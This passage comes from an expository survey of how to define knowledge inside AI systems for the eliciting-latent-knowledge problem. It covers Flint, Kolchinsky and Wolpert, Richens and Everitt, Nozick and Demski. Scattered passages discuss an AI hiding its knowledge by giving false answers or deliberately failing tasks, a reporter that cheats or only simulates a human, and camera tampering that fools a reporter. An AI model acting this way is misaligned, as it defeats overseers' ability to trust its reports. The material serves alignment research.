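proj(1[s(y) ∈ α] × s(θ)) ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ,

where s(θ) is θ after the replacement, 1[…] keeps only the triples that meet the condition in brackets, and "proj" removes α. In words, physics has left an output open only if a different output would have been compatible with the same physical state.

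Take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is on. Suppose the program's output is 1.

| Hypothesis | Can α be {0, 1}? | Can α be {1}? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lamp is on exactly when the output is 1 | No, because an output of 0 with the lamp on contradicts Θ | Yes |
| The lamp is always on, whatever the output | Yes | Yes |

Under the first hypothesis, α must be {1}, so physics has run the program. Under the second, the program may or may not have run.

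The last cell of the table shows a problem. Removing assignments other than y from α only discards more probability in the second condition, so the smaller set always passes the test if the larger one did. The transform can therefore show that physics must have run a program, but never that it hasn't. Suppose an agent wants a program that simulates suffering not to run. The worst case always includes the program running, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Kosoy's original theory avoids this by allowing only preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse, which excludes many preferences that people have. Later versions are attempts to remove this restriction.

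The transform also depends on which mathematical facts the hypothesis leaves open. If Θ already fixes the program's output as 1, then replacing 1 with 0 always contradicts Θ, and the program counts as having run even if nothing physical depends on it. Checking the conditions directly is also impractical, because even three programs with one-bit outputs have 8 possible assignments, which gives 8^8, or about 17 million, functions s.

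This theory no longer defines knowledge by prediction. If the robot can't see the lamp or anything the lamp affects, the two hypotheses in the table predict the same observations but differ on whether physics must have run the program, and the agent's preferences can depend on that difference. Its evidence still comes only from its observations, so the choice between such hypotheses depends on the prior, as it did for the spaceship that no signal can reach. The theory also describes what matters in terms of programs, so to apply it to the vault, someone would first have to say which programs physics runs only when the diamond is there.

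## Knowledge as stored information and as successful action

To use Kosoy's theory to determine whether a program has run, someone must first supply the program. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, assumes less. He imagines a closed physical system, such as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asks what it means at the level of physics to claim that knowledge is accumulating in one region of it.

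*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), the opening post of this series, sets two conditions for a definition of knowledge. The definition must count anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future as accumulating knowledge, and it may not treat "agent" or "computer" as basic terms.

Flint's task is different from scoring a predictor. He wants to find out whether a robot vacuum cleaner has unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology. Log loss requires a machine that outputs probabilities and somebody who knows where to read them, and Flint assumes neither. He also wouldn't trust the output, because an AI system could hide its knowledge by giving false answers or deliberately losing bets, and its log loss would then measure the quality of those false answers.

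### Resemblance

On the simplest account, a region accumulates knowledge if it looks more and more like the whole system, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a map of the container on it. A map in a computer's memory is a counterexample. If the memory stores the vase's position as two numbers, inspecting the chip at any single moment won't reveal anything that looks like a vase on a table.

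A better definition should therefore work for any code.

### Mutual information

Mutual information meets that requirement. For a region X and its surroundings Y it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is the entropy, or average uncertainty in bits. Flint's second candidate is that knowledge accumulates in a region when this quantity increases.

Suppose a computer scans the container for an object that is equally likely to be in any of 8 places, and stores its location in memory. Before the scan, the location has an entropy of 3 bits, the blank memory has none, and the two together have 3, so their mutual information is zero. After the scan, the location and the memory have 3 bits each but still only 3 together, because each determines the other, so their mutual information is 3 bits. Someone could measure this increase by setting up the container many times with the object in different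 places, without knowing the code or even that the region is a computer.

However, the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's metal case. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these traces could contain as much information about the object's location as the computer's memory does. For the same reason, a rock in orbit around the Earth would acquire a vast amount of information about human affairs.

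One reply is that noise can erase the imprint. Suppose an atom in the case changes state when the object is in the front half of the container, but an unrelated vibration, present half the time, reverses the effect. The atom is then equally likely to be in either state wherever the object is, so its state alone carries no information about the object's location. Anyone with a record of the vibration could undo the reversal and recover 1 bit. One-time pads, which hide a message by combining it with random bits, work the same way. An observer with a realistic prior doesn't know all the vibrations, so for that observer the case may contain no information about the object.

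The reply works only if the noise is complete. If 1,000 atoms each recorded the correct half with probability 0.55, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The reply also fails to provide part of what Flint was looking for. Whether the atom holds 1 bit or none depends on which vibrations one treats as known, so mutual information depends on a probability distribution as well as on the physical region.

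Self-knowledge causes a separate problem. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws up a circuit diagram has learned something about itself. But the mutual information between any object and itself is the object's entropy, so even a rock is a perfect map of itself in this sense, and drawing the diagram need not change the computer's entropy. One reader suggested comparing the part of the computer that holds the diagram with the rest, which helps in this case but requires someone to identify that part first.

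A commenter on Flint's opening post accepted all the consequences, including that a rock described particle by particle knows about human affairs, because a patient enough examiner could read them off it. Another commenter asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. Flint replied that he would worry much less about a robot that had recorded videos of people than about one that had worked out their psychology, even if the videos contained everything needed to work it out. He wants a definition that picks out information the machine is ready to act on.

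Demski proposed keeping mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and building the other kinds on it. He defines know-how as the ability to take part successfully in a pattern, so even a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole. An object learns, relative to a goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it meets that goal. Information is accessible relative to the goal if it helps the object meet the goal. If talking beside a sleeping person slightly rearranges a few of their cells, the sleeper gains information but can't use it.

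This gives the intended result for the computer. The object's location is accessible to the computer relative to the goal of fetching it, and the traces in the metal are not. Flint liked the approach but pointed out that it requires a physical definition of a goal, which neither of them had.

### Digital abstraction layers and the camera that records everything

Flint's third candidate is meant to separate memory from stray traces without mentioning goals. It relies on a digital abstraction layer, a way of sorting a system's detailed physical states into groups so that the present group predicts the next one. In a memory cell, a huge number of electron arrangements count as "high" and the rest as "low". Anyone who knows whether each cell is high or low can predict the computer's next step without knowing where any electron is.

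Most groupings fail this test. Conway's Game of Life can run a simulation of itself, with each large cell made of thousands of small ones. Grouping grids by their pattern of large cells gives a digital abstraction layer, because the large cells follow the same rule as the small ones. Grouping them by whether each row has an odd or even number of black cells doesn't give one, because two grids can have the same rows odd and the same rows even but develop differently.

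Under this definition, a region accumulates knowledge when the groups in its digital layer gain mutual information with the detailed state of the whole system. Computer memory qualifies, as does the genome, where each of the four DNA bases stores 2 bits. The traces in the computer's case don't qualify because they aren't part of a digital layer. The definition also explains why the computer that maps its own circuits gains knowledge and a rock doesn't. The computer's memory cells gain information about its detailed physical state, and a rock has no memory cells.

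A camera that stores every frame is a counterexample to this definition. In the room with the vase, it records 864 million bits a day. A second machine receives the same frames, infers that people move the vase every evening, stores that rule in 1,000 bits, and deletes the recording. Its memory can then hold at most 1,000 bits of mutual information with the room, far less than a recorder can hold when the scene is varied. By this definition, the second machine lost knowledge when it replaced the recording with the rule.

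The problem affects any definition based only on mutual information, not just those involving digital layers. Processing data without making new observations can never increase the data's mutual information with the world, so such a definition cannot count working something out as a gain in knowledge. Logical induction addressed the same gap by scoring a reasoner on theorems it had not yet proved.

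Several readers tried to account for the work involved. One of them, Chloe Thompson, suggested measuring the knowledge about x in a region r as

K(x) − K(x | r),

where K(x | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given r as input. This needs no probability distribution, so it applies to a single inscribed rock from outer space. It also counts a map that somebody drew correctly by luck. Thompson soon saw that it ignores how long the program takes. For example, the region might hold an encrypted map along with a way to recognise the right key. A short program could try every key, so the measure would credit the region with nearly the whole map even if the search took longer than the age of the universe.

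Another reader proposed measuring the knowledge in a region by counting the yes-or-no questions that a newcomer to the subject could answer by examining it, within a fixed limit on effort. Under a tight limit, a rock contains little knowledge. Flint welcomed the limit and illustrated it with four sources on chemistry: a textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment. Each lets a patient person answer more questions than the one before, but with more work. Many of the questions a person could answer by examining the equipment are ones nobody cares about, such as the distance between two flasks. Flint therefore thought the definition would also need a measure of how useful or general the questions are, and he asked how to define effort.

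Simplicity can't serve as that measure either. A piece of wood carved with the moon's path over many nights is a very simple record. Flint points out that a textbook on Newton's mechanics helps people act in far more ways, even if it is physically more complicated.

### Action that fits one state of the world

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, therefore considers what a machine does instead of what a region stores. His example is a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to transmit one message. At the start, it would do equally well wherever the satellite was. As it gathers signals and settles on a position, it becomes more likely to succeed if the satellite is there and more likely to fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Just before it transmits, its success depends almost entirely on whether the satellite is at that position.

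On Flint's fourth definition, a machine accumulates knowledge to the extent that its actions become fitted to one particular configuration of its environment. This reverses a common view that knowledge makes people more flexible. Flint considers someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. That person then copes better in many possible worlds, but worse in those where search engines give false answers.

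To measure this, Flint imagines running the machine in one environment, then moving it to another without warning. The machine's knowledge of the first environment is how much worse it performs in the second than if it had started there, averaged over many similar environments.

He applies the test to go-karts. One steers by camera and prepares for each bend as it approaches. Another drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, corrects slightly and carries on. A third drives like the second but also records everything its sensors receive. With invented times, and a damaged fourth kart that Flint doesn't discuss, the results might be as follows:

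| Go-kart | Left bend, approached normally | Left bend, moved there from a right bend | Time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans with a camera | 10 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Drives until it hits a wall | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 0 seconds |
| The same, but records everything | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 0 seconds |
| The same, but bent a wheel in the right bend | 20 seconds | 24 seconds | 4 seconds |

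Unlike the third definition, the test gives the recorder no credit. But it gives the kart with the bent wheel as much credit as the planner, because it measures any lasting effect of the first environment that is a handicap in the second. It also misses general knowledge. A kart that had learned in the right bend how its brakes respond would do better in the left bend as a result, which would count against it under the test.

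Flint's own counterexample is a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks, and nobody ever uses the map. No action depended on it, so under this definition no knowledge accumulated, although anyone on board could have watched the map improve. Including actions the crew would have taken later does not fix the definition, because the ship may have been heading into a storm it was certain not to survive. The case matters for the vacuum cleaner because, if the machine has a model of human psychology, its owner would like to know that before it first acts on the model.

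In the comments, Charlie Steiner suggests that people call a map knowledge even before anyone has read it because they expect there to be somebody who can. To predict this from the positions of the atoms, one would have to model the possible readers as well. Another reply to *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* distinguishes how much knowledge a region contains from how easily a particular agent can extract it. On this view, the unused recorder and the map both contain knowledge, but the map's is easier for a navigator to extract, since he can steer by the map at once but would have to watch thousands of hours of film to work out the same coastline.

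The commenter johnswentworth offers an economist's version, in which an agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world but must choose the same action in states it can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to heat them the same way. A slip of paper with a different mark for each kind removes this constraint, even if the smith never lights the forge. The ship's map likewise increases what the crew could do, even if the storm prevents them from doing it. This version requires an agent with a set of possible actions, which Flint had hoped to avoid.

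### Success in pursuit of a goal

Engineers often treat usefulness as enough for knowledge. *Acting with Reasoning*, part of an AI textbook, describes the knowledge in an AI system as "not necessarily true" and "justified only as being useful". This drops the truth condition from the traditional analysis of knowledge, so a false belief can count as knowledge if it is useful. For example, a driver who thinks that a bridge closes at five, when it closes at six, always gets across in time, but few people would say that the driver knows when the bridge closes.

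A commenter on *ELK Thought Dump* gave a fuller definition of knowledge, based on successful action instead of the ability to predict observations. Under this definition, a system contains knowledge if the agent that built it can achieve its goals, in the environments it is likely to face, by using the system to work out which actions to take. An address written on paper counts as knowledge even after the writer has forgotten it. Plans for nuclear weapons on a memory stick would not be knowledge in a universe without life, because nobody could use them.

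The definition considers a range of environments, so it rules out most lucky successes. It also allows for degrees of knowledge. Alice knows something about cars if she can drive one to the shop for food, and more if she can get there in a car that has broken down. The ship's map counts as knowledge if the crew's likely environments include calm seas. In the version with the inescapable storm, whether the map counts depends on whether "likely" refers to the crew's expectations or to those of someone who has seen the forecast.

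The commenter suggests testing whether Alice knows more than Bob by giving her Bob's preferences, running her in many environments, and seeing how well she does by his standards. The same method is supposed to show whether someone has passed her knowledge to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If Alice knows where to find a steel mine, a machine that learns this from her should make more paperclips with the same resources.

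One reply objected that this assumes goals can be cleanly separated from beliefs. Nobody can give Alice Bob's preferences and leave her knowledge unchanged without already knowing which parts of her are preferences and which are knowledge. The objection is strong because goals and beliefs often can't be told apart from behaviour alone. The robot beside its charger stayed because it gave the next room only a 0.4 chance of being safe, which made moving worth 0.4 a step. Moving would also be worth 0.4 a step to a robot that gave the room a 0.8 chance of being safe but valued what it would get there at only 0.5 a step. Both robots stay, so their choice doesn't show which has the more accurate belief.

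In 1982, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, treated knowledge and goals as a pair. *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies* quotes his description of an observer who "ascribes knowledge and goals" to an agent to predict its behaviour. In Newell's account, the observer chooses the combination that makes the behaviour intelligible. This is a sensible way to understand a colleague, but an observer who assigns the wrong goals will also get the knowledge wrong.

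A second reply suggested testing Alice on many different goals, so she could get credit for knowing things she doesn't care about. If the tester sets the goals, and Alice really pursues them, the ambiguity between beliefs and preferences largely disappears.

### Information that keeps a system going

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert base their definition of semantic information on survival rather than goals. In *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics* (2018), they define a system's semantic information as the information about its environment that helps it continue to exist. They identify this information by scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment. Let x be the initial state of the system and y that of its environment, with joint distribution p(x, y). Full scrambling replaces this with p(x) × p(y), which leaves the probabilities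 of the system's states and the environment's states unchanged but removes all the information each carries about the other.

The value of the stored information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

where V measures the system's viability at some later time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of the system's later state, since a living body stays within a narrow range of states and a decaying one does not. To find how many bits matter, they consider partial scramblings, each of which preserves only some distinctions between states of the environment. The amount of semantic information is

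S = min I_φ(X; Y), over all partial scramblings φ with V_φ = V(actual),

where I_φ is the mutual information left after the scrambling φ. In words, S is the smallest amount of information with which the system would be exactly as viable as it is.

Suppose a robot must reach a charger that is equally likely to be in any of 8 locations, arranged in 4 pairs. The robot's memory stores the charger's location (3 bits) and whether a lamp is on (1 bit). The robot goes to the stored location and has enough power left to try the other location in the same pair. For simplicity, let the robot's viability be the chance that it reaches the charger.

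| What the memory still reflects | Mutual information | Chance of reaching the charger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place and lamp | 4 bits | 1 |
| Place | 3 bits | 1 |
| Pair of places | 2 bits | 1 |
| Half of the room | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1/4 |

The robot has 2 bits of semantic information. The lamp doesn't affect its survival, and neither does the difference between the two places in a pair. Traces of light in its casing contribute nothing, because scrambling them would not change where the robot goes. The definition also excludes Flint's rock, as long as the traces don't affect how long the rock lasts. It doesn't require anyone to identify an agent or a goal first, but someone does have to draw the boundary between system and environment and choose how long to wait before measuring survival. The definition could help with choosing the boundary, by favouring boundaries inside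 which a lot of information contributes to survival.

Survival is too narrow a purpose to capture everything a system knows. If the robot's battery never ran down, its memory of the charger's place would have no effect on its survival and would stop counting as knowledge, even though the memory itself hadn't changed. The map on the doomed ship doesn't count either. A bomb-disposal robot that uses accurate information to reach a bomb, and is destroyed there, would have lasted longer with scrambled information, so by this standard its information has negative value. The entropy measure can also give success and failure the same score. If one records only whether the robot's battery is charged or flat, a robot that is certain to have a flat battery has zero entropy, just like one that is certain to have a charged battery.

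### What success at many tasks requires

A system's success at a single goal, such as survival, shows only that it has the information needed for that goal. Two theorems show what follows if a system succeeds at many different tasks. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment of connected variables. The environment can be changed by intervening on individual variables, or by choosing at random among several such interventions. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to work out which variables cause which others, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect its reward.

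Suppose a switch controls a lamp unreliably, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for saying correctly whether the lamp is on. To find out what the agent has learned, an experimenter holds the switch up and, with a probability q that the agent knows, forces the lamp off. If the switch alone would turn on the lamp with probability p, the lamp is on with probability (1 − q) × p, and the best answer changes from "on" to "off" when this falls below one half. If the agent changes its answer at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. By repeating the test with the switch held down, the experimenter can work out from the agent's answers how much the switch affects the lamp, without asking about this causal fact directly.

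The result requires that the agent's decision not alter the variables that determine its reward, which excludes ordinary planning. It also requires that no single decision be best after every change, since otherwise an agent could succeed without learning anything. Even then, the result may not hold in exceptional environments whose probabilities happen to balance exactly. If the agent's decisions are only nearly the best, its model is approximate, and the model's errors shrink to zero as the agent's regret does.

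Richens and colleagues cover planning in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025). Their agent receives a goal and takes a series of actions to achieve it. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. Goals can have up to n parts, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

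Suppose a lever opens a door with probability P. The experimenter gives the agent a choice of two ways to succeed. It can press a blue button and then need the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a red button and then need it to open more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button with the more likely condition. If it changes from red to blue when k reaches 80, P must be close to 0.8. The same method works for every action in every state, and the error in each estimate is at most

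√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06. The formula holds because the number of openings rarely falls far from its average. The agent must choose a condition that has a fair chance of being met, so the point where it changes its choice can't be far from that average either. The guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that is competent only at goals with a single immediate step, because its choices need not determine the probabilities at all.

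These theorems partly restore the link between success and prediction. If an agent is good enough at enough tasks, its choices contain a predictive model of what its possible actions would do. Perfect predictions along one history don't guarantee such a model, as in the example of the robot that never left its charger. The model also covers states of the environment, not only one machine's future inputs.

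But the experimenter has to name those states to set the goals. In the vault, goals about camera frames could reveal only what the agent expects the camera to show. To learn whether it expects the diamond to be there, the experimenter would have to set a goal about the diamond and be sure that the agent understood it that way. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, but the difficulty in the vault is that the camera doesn't show the full state.

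The theorems also leave Flint's original question about location open. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would determine the same model, even if no part of the table resembled a model or served as one. The experimenter also infers the model from the agent's actions, the evidence Flint wanted to avoid relying on. An agent that deliberately fails at some of its tasks doesn't meet the condition on δ, so the experimenter may infer a false model from its choices, or none, however much the agent knows.

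## Knowledge as tracking the truth and as what two agents can translate

The driver who thought the bridge closed at five, when it closed at six, always got across in time despite being wrong about the closing time. Robert Nozick's truth-tracking theory makes truth a requirement for knowledge again. It also requires the belief to depend on the facts, so that if they had been different, the belief would have been different too.

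### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, proposed that a person S knows a claim p if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Conditions 3 and 4, which philosophers call sensitivity and adherence, replace justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains sensitivity in terms of close possible worlds, situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. In close worlds where p is false, S must not believe p. If a belief is true by accident, there is a close world where the belief is false and S still holds it.

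In Gettier's example, Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and this belief fails this test. Smith himself gets the job, so the belief would have been false if he had been carrying nine coins, but he would still have held it because of the coins in Jones's pocket.

The same test deals with lotteries. Suppose someone's only reason for believing that a ticket lost is that the odds against it were a million to one. They would believe this even if the ticket had won, so they don't know that it lost. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, which defends a related theory, traces sensitivity conditions to Fred Dretske and others in the early 1970s. It reports that many philosophers thought these theories handled Gettier cases and lotteries well but ran into other difficulties.

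A standard objection uses a science fiction story that Nozick discusses, in which someone has floated in a tank since birth while psychologists stimulate his brain. Suppose a woman is reading at a table. If she were somewhere else, such as the kitchen, she would not believe she was at a table, so her belief that she is at one counts as knowledge. She also believes that she is not in a tank having experiences of a table, but she would still believe this if it were false, so it doesn't count as knowledge. According to the theory, she therefore knows that she is at a table but doesn't know something that obviously follows from it. Nozick accepted this consequence, but many philosophers do not.

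A guard who watches the vault's camera feed is in the same position. If any thief likely to take the diamond would leave its pedestal empty, the guard can know that the diamond is there, even though he can't know that nobody has put a perfect picture in front of the lens.

### From counterfactuals to conditional probabilities

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski uses Nozick's conditions to decide when to trust a reporter, the component that answers questions about what the vault's predictor knows. He changes the meaning of "would" in conditions 3 and 4 and uses a row of dominoes to explain why.

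A predictor has seen someone push the first domino and knows that nothing will interfere with the row, so it knows that the last domino will fall. Testing its sensitivity by causal intervention would mean holding the last domino upright and leaving everything before it unchanged. The predictor would still expect it to fall, because it would have seen the same things. It therefore fails condition 3, and on this reading nobody could know an event in advance by knowing its causes.

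Demski replaces the intervention with a conditional probability. Here, that is how often the predictor expects a fall when the last domino stays up for any reason. Suppose someone pushes the first domino in 500 runs out of 1,000, and the row jams in 5 of those. The predictor expects a fall whenever it sees a push. The last domino stays up in 505 runs, and the predictor wrongly expects a fall in only 5 of them, or about 1 per cent, so by this measure it tracks the truth very well.

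A defender of Nozick could reply that in the closest world where the last domino stays up, nobody pushed the first one. This reply works only if that world is closer than one where somebody holds the last domino up. Demski's version avoids this question.

In the vault, nobody can check condition 1 directly, and condition 2 requires finding out what the predictor believes, which is the problem the reporter has to solve. Demski therefore merges conditions 3 and 4 into a single requirement, a high correlation between a claim and the reporter's assertion of it. He considers this necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter.

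Suppose the probability that the diamond is in the vault is 0.9 before anyone asks. The reporter answers "yes" in 99 per cent of the cases where the diamond is there and 2 per cent of those where it is gone. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a "yes" is

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.891 / 0.893 ≈ 0.998.

Now suppose that someone tampers with the camera so that the reporter always answers "yes" when the diamond is gone.

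| | Before tampering | After tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" when the diamond is there | 99% | 99% |
| "Yes" when the diamond is gone | 2% | 100% |
| Probability of the diamond after a "yes" | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the diamond after a "no" | 0.08 | 1 |

After the tampering, a "yes" barely changes the probability that the diamond is there. A "no" would now prove that it is there, because the reporter gives that answer only by mistake. Demski warns that people must distinguish the correlation during training from the correlation once the system is in use. The human simulator, the reporter that answers as a human observer would, can score perfectly in training and badly in use.

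The probability before asking matters too. If the vault held the diamond only 1 per cent of the time, a "yes" from the untampered reporter would raise that probability to just one third.

Conditional probabilities don't answer every objection to Nozick. Williams (2017), in *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock*, defends a counterexample he devised with Neil Sinhababu. A clock runs steadily backwards from 5:00 to 4:00 while the real time goes from 4:00 to 5:00. Someone who thinks the clock is normal wakes up, glances at it at exactly 4:30, and correctly believes that it is 4:30. At any other moment in that hour the clock would not have shown 4:30, so the belief meets all four of Nozick's conditions, but it seems right only by luck. Murray Clarke, Fred Adams and John Barker have defended the truth-tracking theories against this case.

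Demski's version gives the same result, because during that hour the clock shows 4:30 when and only when it is 4:30. Anyone who knows this can trust the clock when it shows 4:30, and trust is all that Demski wants from the reporter. But the person who woke up doesn't know it. High correlation makes an answer reliable for someone who is aware of the correlation, but it doesn't make the answer knowledge for whoever relies on it.

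### Judging one agent's beliefs from another's point of view

Anyone working out the probabilities in the table needs a concept of a diamond. A predictor that assigns probabilities only to its own camera frames has no event "the diamond is gone" to condition on. Demski therefore has to explain how a machine's state can be about what another agent would call a diamond.

The correspondence theory of truth compares a true belief to an accurate map. A map's scale and key show how to compare it with the land, and Demski asks what shows how to compare a belief with the world. The logician Alfred Tarski's schema, in which "the vase is on the table" is true if and only if the vase is on the table, doesn't answer this, because it names the correspondence without explaining what it consists of.

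Philosophers sometimes imagine a radical interpreter, who knows every relevant physical fact and uses those facts to work out what a stranger's language means. Demski objects that anyone describing this interpreter must decide what form the facts take, such as particles, fields or something nobody has thought of yet. The theory of meaning would then rest on an assumption about what reality is made of, and he considers that assumption a variant of realizability. He prefers to imagine one limited agent, Alice, judging the beliefs of another, Bob. Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, so she may be wrong when she calls one of them true.

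Suppose Alice and Bob sit on opposite sides of a table. Alice faces north and believes the vase is to the left of the lamp, and Bob faces south and believes it is to the right. Both beliefs translate into the third-person statement "the vase is west of the lamp". Once Alice has translated both beliefs, she only has to check whether the translations are the same.

A commenter on *ELK Thought Dump* pointed out that this test covers only agreement between Alice and Bob. If someone has secretly moved the vase to the east of the lamp, the translation is still perfect even though both beliefs are false. Demski acknowledges that an explanation of truth independent of any agent is still missing.

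### Meaning as a causal match

Alice's translation was easy because she knew which way Bob was facing. Demski long thought that causal structure could provide the equivalent information for any machine. Under this theory, which he calls counterfactual correspondence, a model means whatever it causally matches. For example, raising the air pressure at one point in a computer model of a hurricane has effects much like those of raising it at the same point in the real hurricane. To find where a predictor represents a hurricane, people would search its computation for variables that affect one another as wind, pressure and rain do.

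People may be wrong about causes, and a better predictor may have a different causal model. Demski suggests measuring the mismatch with each of several causal models and averaging the results, weighted by how probable people think each model is.

The theory fails because much reasoning goes from effects to causes. Suppose the machine with the microphone detects a crash and infers that the vase has fallen. The fall caused the crash, but inside the machine, the record of the crash causes the belief about the fall.

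| What someone changes | Effect in the room | Effect in the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sound | Playing a recorded crash leaves the vase on the table | Writing a crash into the sound record changes the vase variable to "fallen" |
| The vase | Pushing it off the table causes a crash | Setting the vase variable to "fallen" leaves the sound record unchanged |

Demski's own example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for drawing conclusions from a Bayes net. It starts with a guess for every variable and repeatedly revises each guess based on the others, so a guess about an effect can change a guess about its cause. The computer's physical process then doesn't match the process the net describes, even if the net represents every cause correctly.

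A second attempt uses the predictor's beliefs about cause and effect, rather than how it came to hold its beliefs. The reporter must also modify the predictor so that it reasons as if someone had made a particular change, such as removing the diamond. The reporter then answers questions about the modified predictor without being told what the change was, and people check whether the answers fit their own causal model.

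This excludes the simplest human simulator, which has no information about the change, but Demski describes a way for a reporter to cheat. When the reporter modifies the predictor, it writes a note such as "suppose the diamond is gone" in one corner of the predictor's memory. To answer questions, it reads the note and works out what a person would answer if the note were true. Its answers fit people's causal beliefs perfectly, but it never uses the predictor's knowledge. It always reads the same part of memory whatever the question, which is suspicious, and Demski leaves open whether a test could exploit this.

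### A shared model that contains the predictor

Demski's proposal 2.1 returns to conditional probabilities. It defines a third-person perspective as a probability distribution over a large set of events, including every step of the predictor's computation and events that people can understand, such as "the diamond is in the vault". The translation of the predictor's state is the probability of each of these human-readable events given the complete record of the computation, or trace:

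P(diamond in the vault | trace).

Suppose one of the predictor's memory cells is on in 99 per cent of the possible worlds where the diamond is there and 2 per cent of those where it is gone. If the shared model starts with a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is there and conditions on the cell being on, the probability rises to 0.998, as it did after the good reporter's "yes". Now suppose another cell in the trace detects the flicker of someone putting up a picture. Among the worlds where the first cell is on, this second cell is on in 0.1 per cent of those with the diamond and 50 per cent of those without it. If the second cell is also on, the probability falls to 0.000891 / 0.001891, or about 0.47, even if a person watching the frames would notice nothing.

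The same shared model can contain several predictors with different sensors and translate all of them. Demski adds that the model should allow for imperfect hardware, since a cell that sometimes switches on by accident provides weaker evidence than one that never does.

This definition specifies what a correct translation is, relative to the shared model, but he concedes that a good enough shared model may be very hard to obtain. If the predictor describes the world in terms of fields unknown to physics, the shared model must already include worlds made of those fields and assign probabilities to diamonds in them. Someone would therefore have to solve one translation problem to build the model before using it to solve another.

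It is also unclear how much the shared model should work out for itself. Suppose the vault opens if the robber enters the trillionth digit of π, and the predictor hasn't calculated that digit. A logically omniscient shared model can derive the digit, so given a trace that includes the robber's plan to enter 7, it would output whether the vault will open, which the predictor doesn't know. People might welcome this extra information, but it isn't a translation of the predictor's knowledge, and running such a model would require simulating possible worlds in enormous detail. A shared model that reasons too little may fail to infer that a number the predictor has already calculated means that the vault will open. Demski wants a model with just enough logical knowledge to understand the predictor, but he doesn't know how to state that amount precisely, let alone build such a model.

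Proposal 2.2 uses human beliefs as the shared model. The reporter's answer to a question X is

P_h(X | trace),

where P_h is the distribution that people would have after perfect inference from their own model of the world. Demski admits that this is a bit absurd, because it amounts to asking idealised people to study the predictor and see what they can find out. If anyone knew how to do that, there would be no problem to solve.

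He nevertheless gives an argument that no reporter could be better. If people would conclude after unlimited reflection that another reporter was more reliable, P_h would already take its answers into account. If they would never conclude this, they could never have a good reason to trust the other reporter, even if it was right. The argument shows that P_h is the best standard people could have reason to adopt, but P_h can still give false answers. If people initially give almost no weight to the correct kind of physics, unlimited reflection on one trace may not overcome that.

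Both proposals suggest that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks the event. Demski thinks this theory of meaning is useful but admits that it doesn't let statements mean anything specific. If the lamp over the pedestal is nearly always on when the diamond is there, a memory cell that tracks the diamond also tracks the lamp, and correlation alone doesn't show which one the cell is about. A commenter suggested that infra-Bayesian physicalism could supply objective facts about which programs run and what they output, but agreed that someone would still have to translate those facts into human language.

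### When two agents can translate their hidden variables

Demski called for a mathematical theory of translation between perspectives, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves some results that could form part of one. It begins with a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make the same predictions with completely different internal workings. But in practice, translation usually succeeds. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word.

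Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Both latents must meet a condition called mediation, which means that the latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other:

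P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).

Alice's latent must also meet a condition called redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to work out its value:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The theorem is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, these two quantities are also always equal. If a is the probability, given that value of Bob's latent, that f₁(X₁) has some particular value, then the probability that both quantities have it is a because they are equal, and a² because they are independent. So a = a², which means that a is 0 or 1, and Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. For the converse,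 Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is redundancy.

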